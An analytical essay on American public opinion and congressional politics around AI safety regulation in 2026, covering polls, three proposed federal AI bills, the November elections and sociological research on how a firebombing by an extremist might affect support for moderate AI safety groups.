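Large majorities of Americans already wanted rules for AI before April 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Answers to comparable questions were similar after the firebombing and the September campaign. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

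In the same poll, about 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another survey, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

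None of this looks like a collapse in support, but a comparison of separate polls would not show a fall of three or four points after the firebombing. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below the figure Ortutay and Sanders reported three weeks later. Some opinions may have changed in between, but different samples and wording could produce a gap of that size on their own.

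Politicians became more willing to propose strict rules. In mid-September, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these proposals had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The same day, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

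Mainstream organizations were willing to work with the safety groups. On 16 September, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies joined them in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that in October the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much technology law also backed a kill switch.

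By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

| | Who tests the models | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
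| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, the measure most vulnerable to a backlash against a halt. The SAFE AI Act goes further, since a regulator could use it to ban fully automated AI research. It has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

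These are proposals, and Congress may pass none of them. The White House's actions are stronger evidence, because it had joined in the September campaign and the president had called the fears a hoax. In October it set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which has since given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration was therefore demanding one of the safety groups' main measures within three months of the campaign.

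Democrats won the November elections in a landslide. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favour safety rules "won big", while Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less and to pass a strong bill early in 2027.

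That forecast could prove right, but the campaign groups' record is weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Donors often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, and a landslide election puts many of them in office. One lost race is also a very small sample. Hashim welcomes stronger AI laws, which is another reason for some caution about this reading.

Other accounts of the election differ in emphasis. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Trahan (2026), the congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, claims in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, arguing that AI mattered because it touched on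 the economy, corruption and a feeling that government serves the wealthy.

### What other worries could hide

All these results measure demand for rules, not trust in the people and groups who warn about extinction, and the two could move in opposite directions. Indian women went on accepting sterilization from clinics that many of them may have distrusted. Americans could likewise want AI regulated while thinking the safety movement is fanatical or corrupt.

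Concerns about jobs and data centres make the problem worse, because they lead people to support restrictions for reasons unrelated to the movement. In an invented example, 70% of people support compulsory safety tests before an attack. The attack causes 5% of the population to stop supporting the tests, but over the same months another 10% start supporting them because they fear unemployment. The next poll finds 75% in favour, so the attack appears to have done no harm, even though support would have reached 80% without it.

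Worries about workers and about human control of AI were both strong in 2026. In the poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. In November, voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. Residents who oppose the buildings usually complain about electricity bills, noise and disruption. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 survey cited by Transformer.

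Concern about one use of AI can turn into support for stopping all of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which Americans who were given information about deceptive uses of AI in politics became more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one. Growing support for a halt in polls may therefore reflect anger about fake videos or lost jobs.

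Campaigners disagree about whether to rely on these other worries. Sherman and the organizer Alex McCoy told Transformer that people worried about jobs, children and data centres could give the movement the political strength it lacks. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction risk from its demands and waste the movement's reputation for expertise. If he is right, support for AI laws could rise while the measures safety groups care about most decline.

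Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly showing some people a report of the firebombing and then asking everyone about safety tests, licensing and particular safety organizations. Worry about jobs would be about equal among those who saw the report and those who didn't, so it could not mask a loss of trust.

### Research on radical flanks

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people blame them for what the extremists do.

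*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group whose aims and tactics varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, although its description had not changed. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

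An earlier paper by two of the same researchers and a co-author, *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), reported six experiments on extreme protest, including blocking roads and vandalism. People supported a movement less when its members used such tactics, and in five of the experiments they also became less favourable to its central cause. These findings are compatible with the later ones, because the later experiments asked about a separate group that had done nothing extreme. Extreme tactics could reduce sympathy for a movement's cause while an organization that avoided them gained supporters. The 2020 results are harder to reconcile with the pooled analysis of 2021, in which violent protest had no clear effect on support.

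Studies of real events conflict as well. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that the news could not have reached, so something else that week may have contributed to the rise.

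Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) found the opposite in Barcelona, where riots broke out over the eviction of squatters in May 2016 while a survey was under way. Support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful anti-austerity campaign that people associated with the squatters, was about 12 points lower among those interviewed after the riots began. Friends of the Earth had a name and history of its own, while 15-M was a loose movement without formal membership. That difference may explain why Friends of the Earth gained support and 15-M lost it, but two cases are too few to establish this.

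Evidence from American riots is also mixed. Wasow (2020) studied the violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He used rainfall as an instrument because rain keeps people off the streets and has no obvious link to how they vote months later, and he estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that both black and white voters became more willing to fund public schools.

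The AI safety movement resembles both Friends of the Earth and 15-M in some respects. PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety have names, rules and staff who can disown an attacker, but many people use "AI safety" for the whole field and could not tell one group from another. The firebombing differs from the violence in these studies because prosecutors have charged one man who belonged to no group and may have been psychotic. People may separate him from the movement more easily than they separate rioters from the crowd around them.
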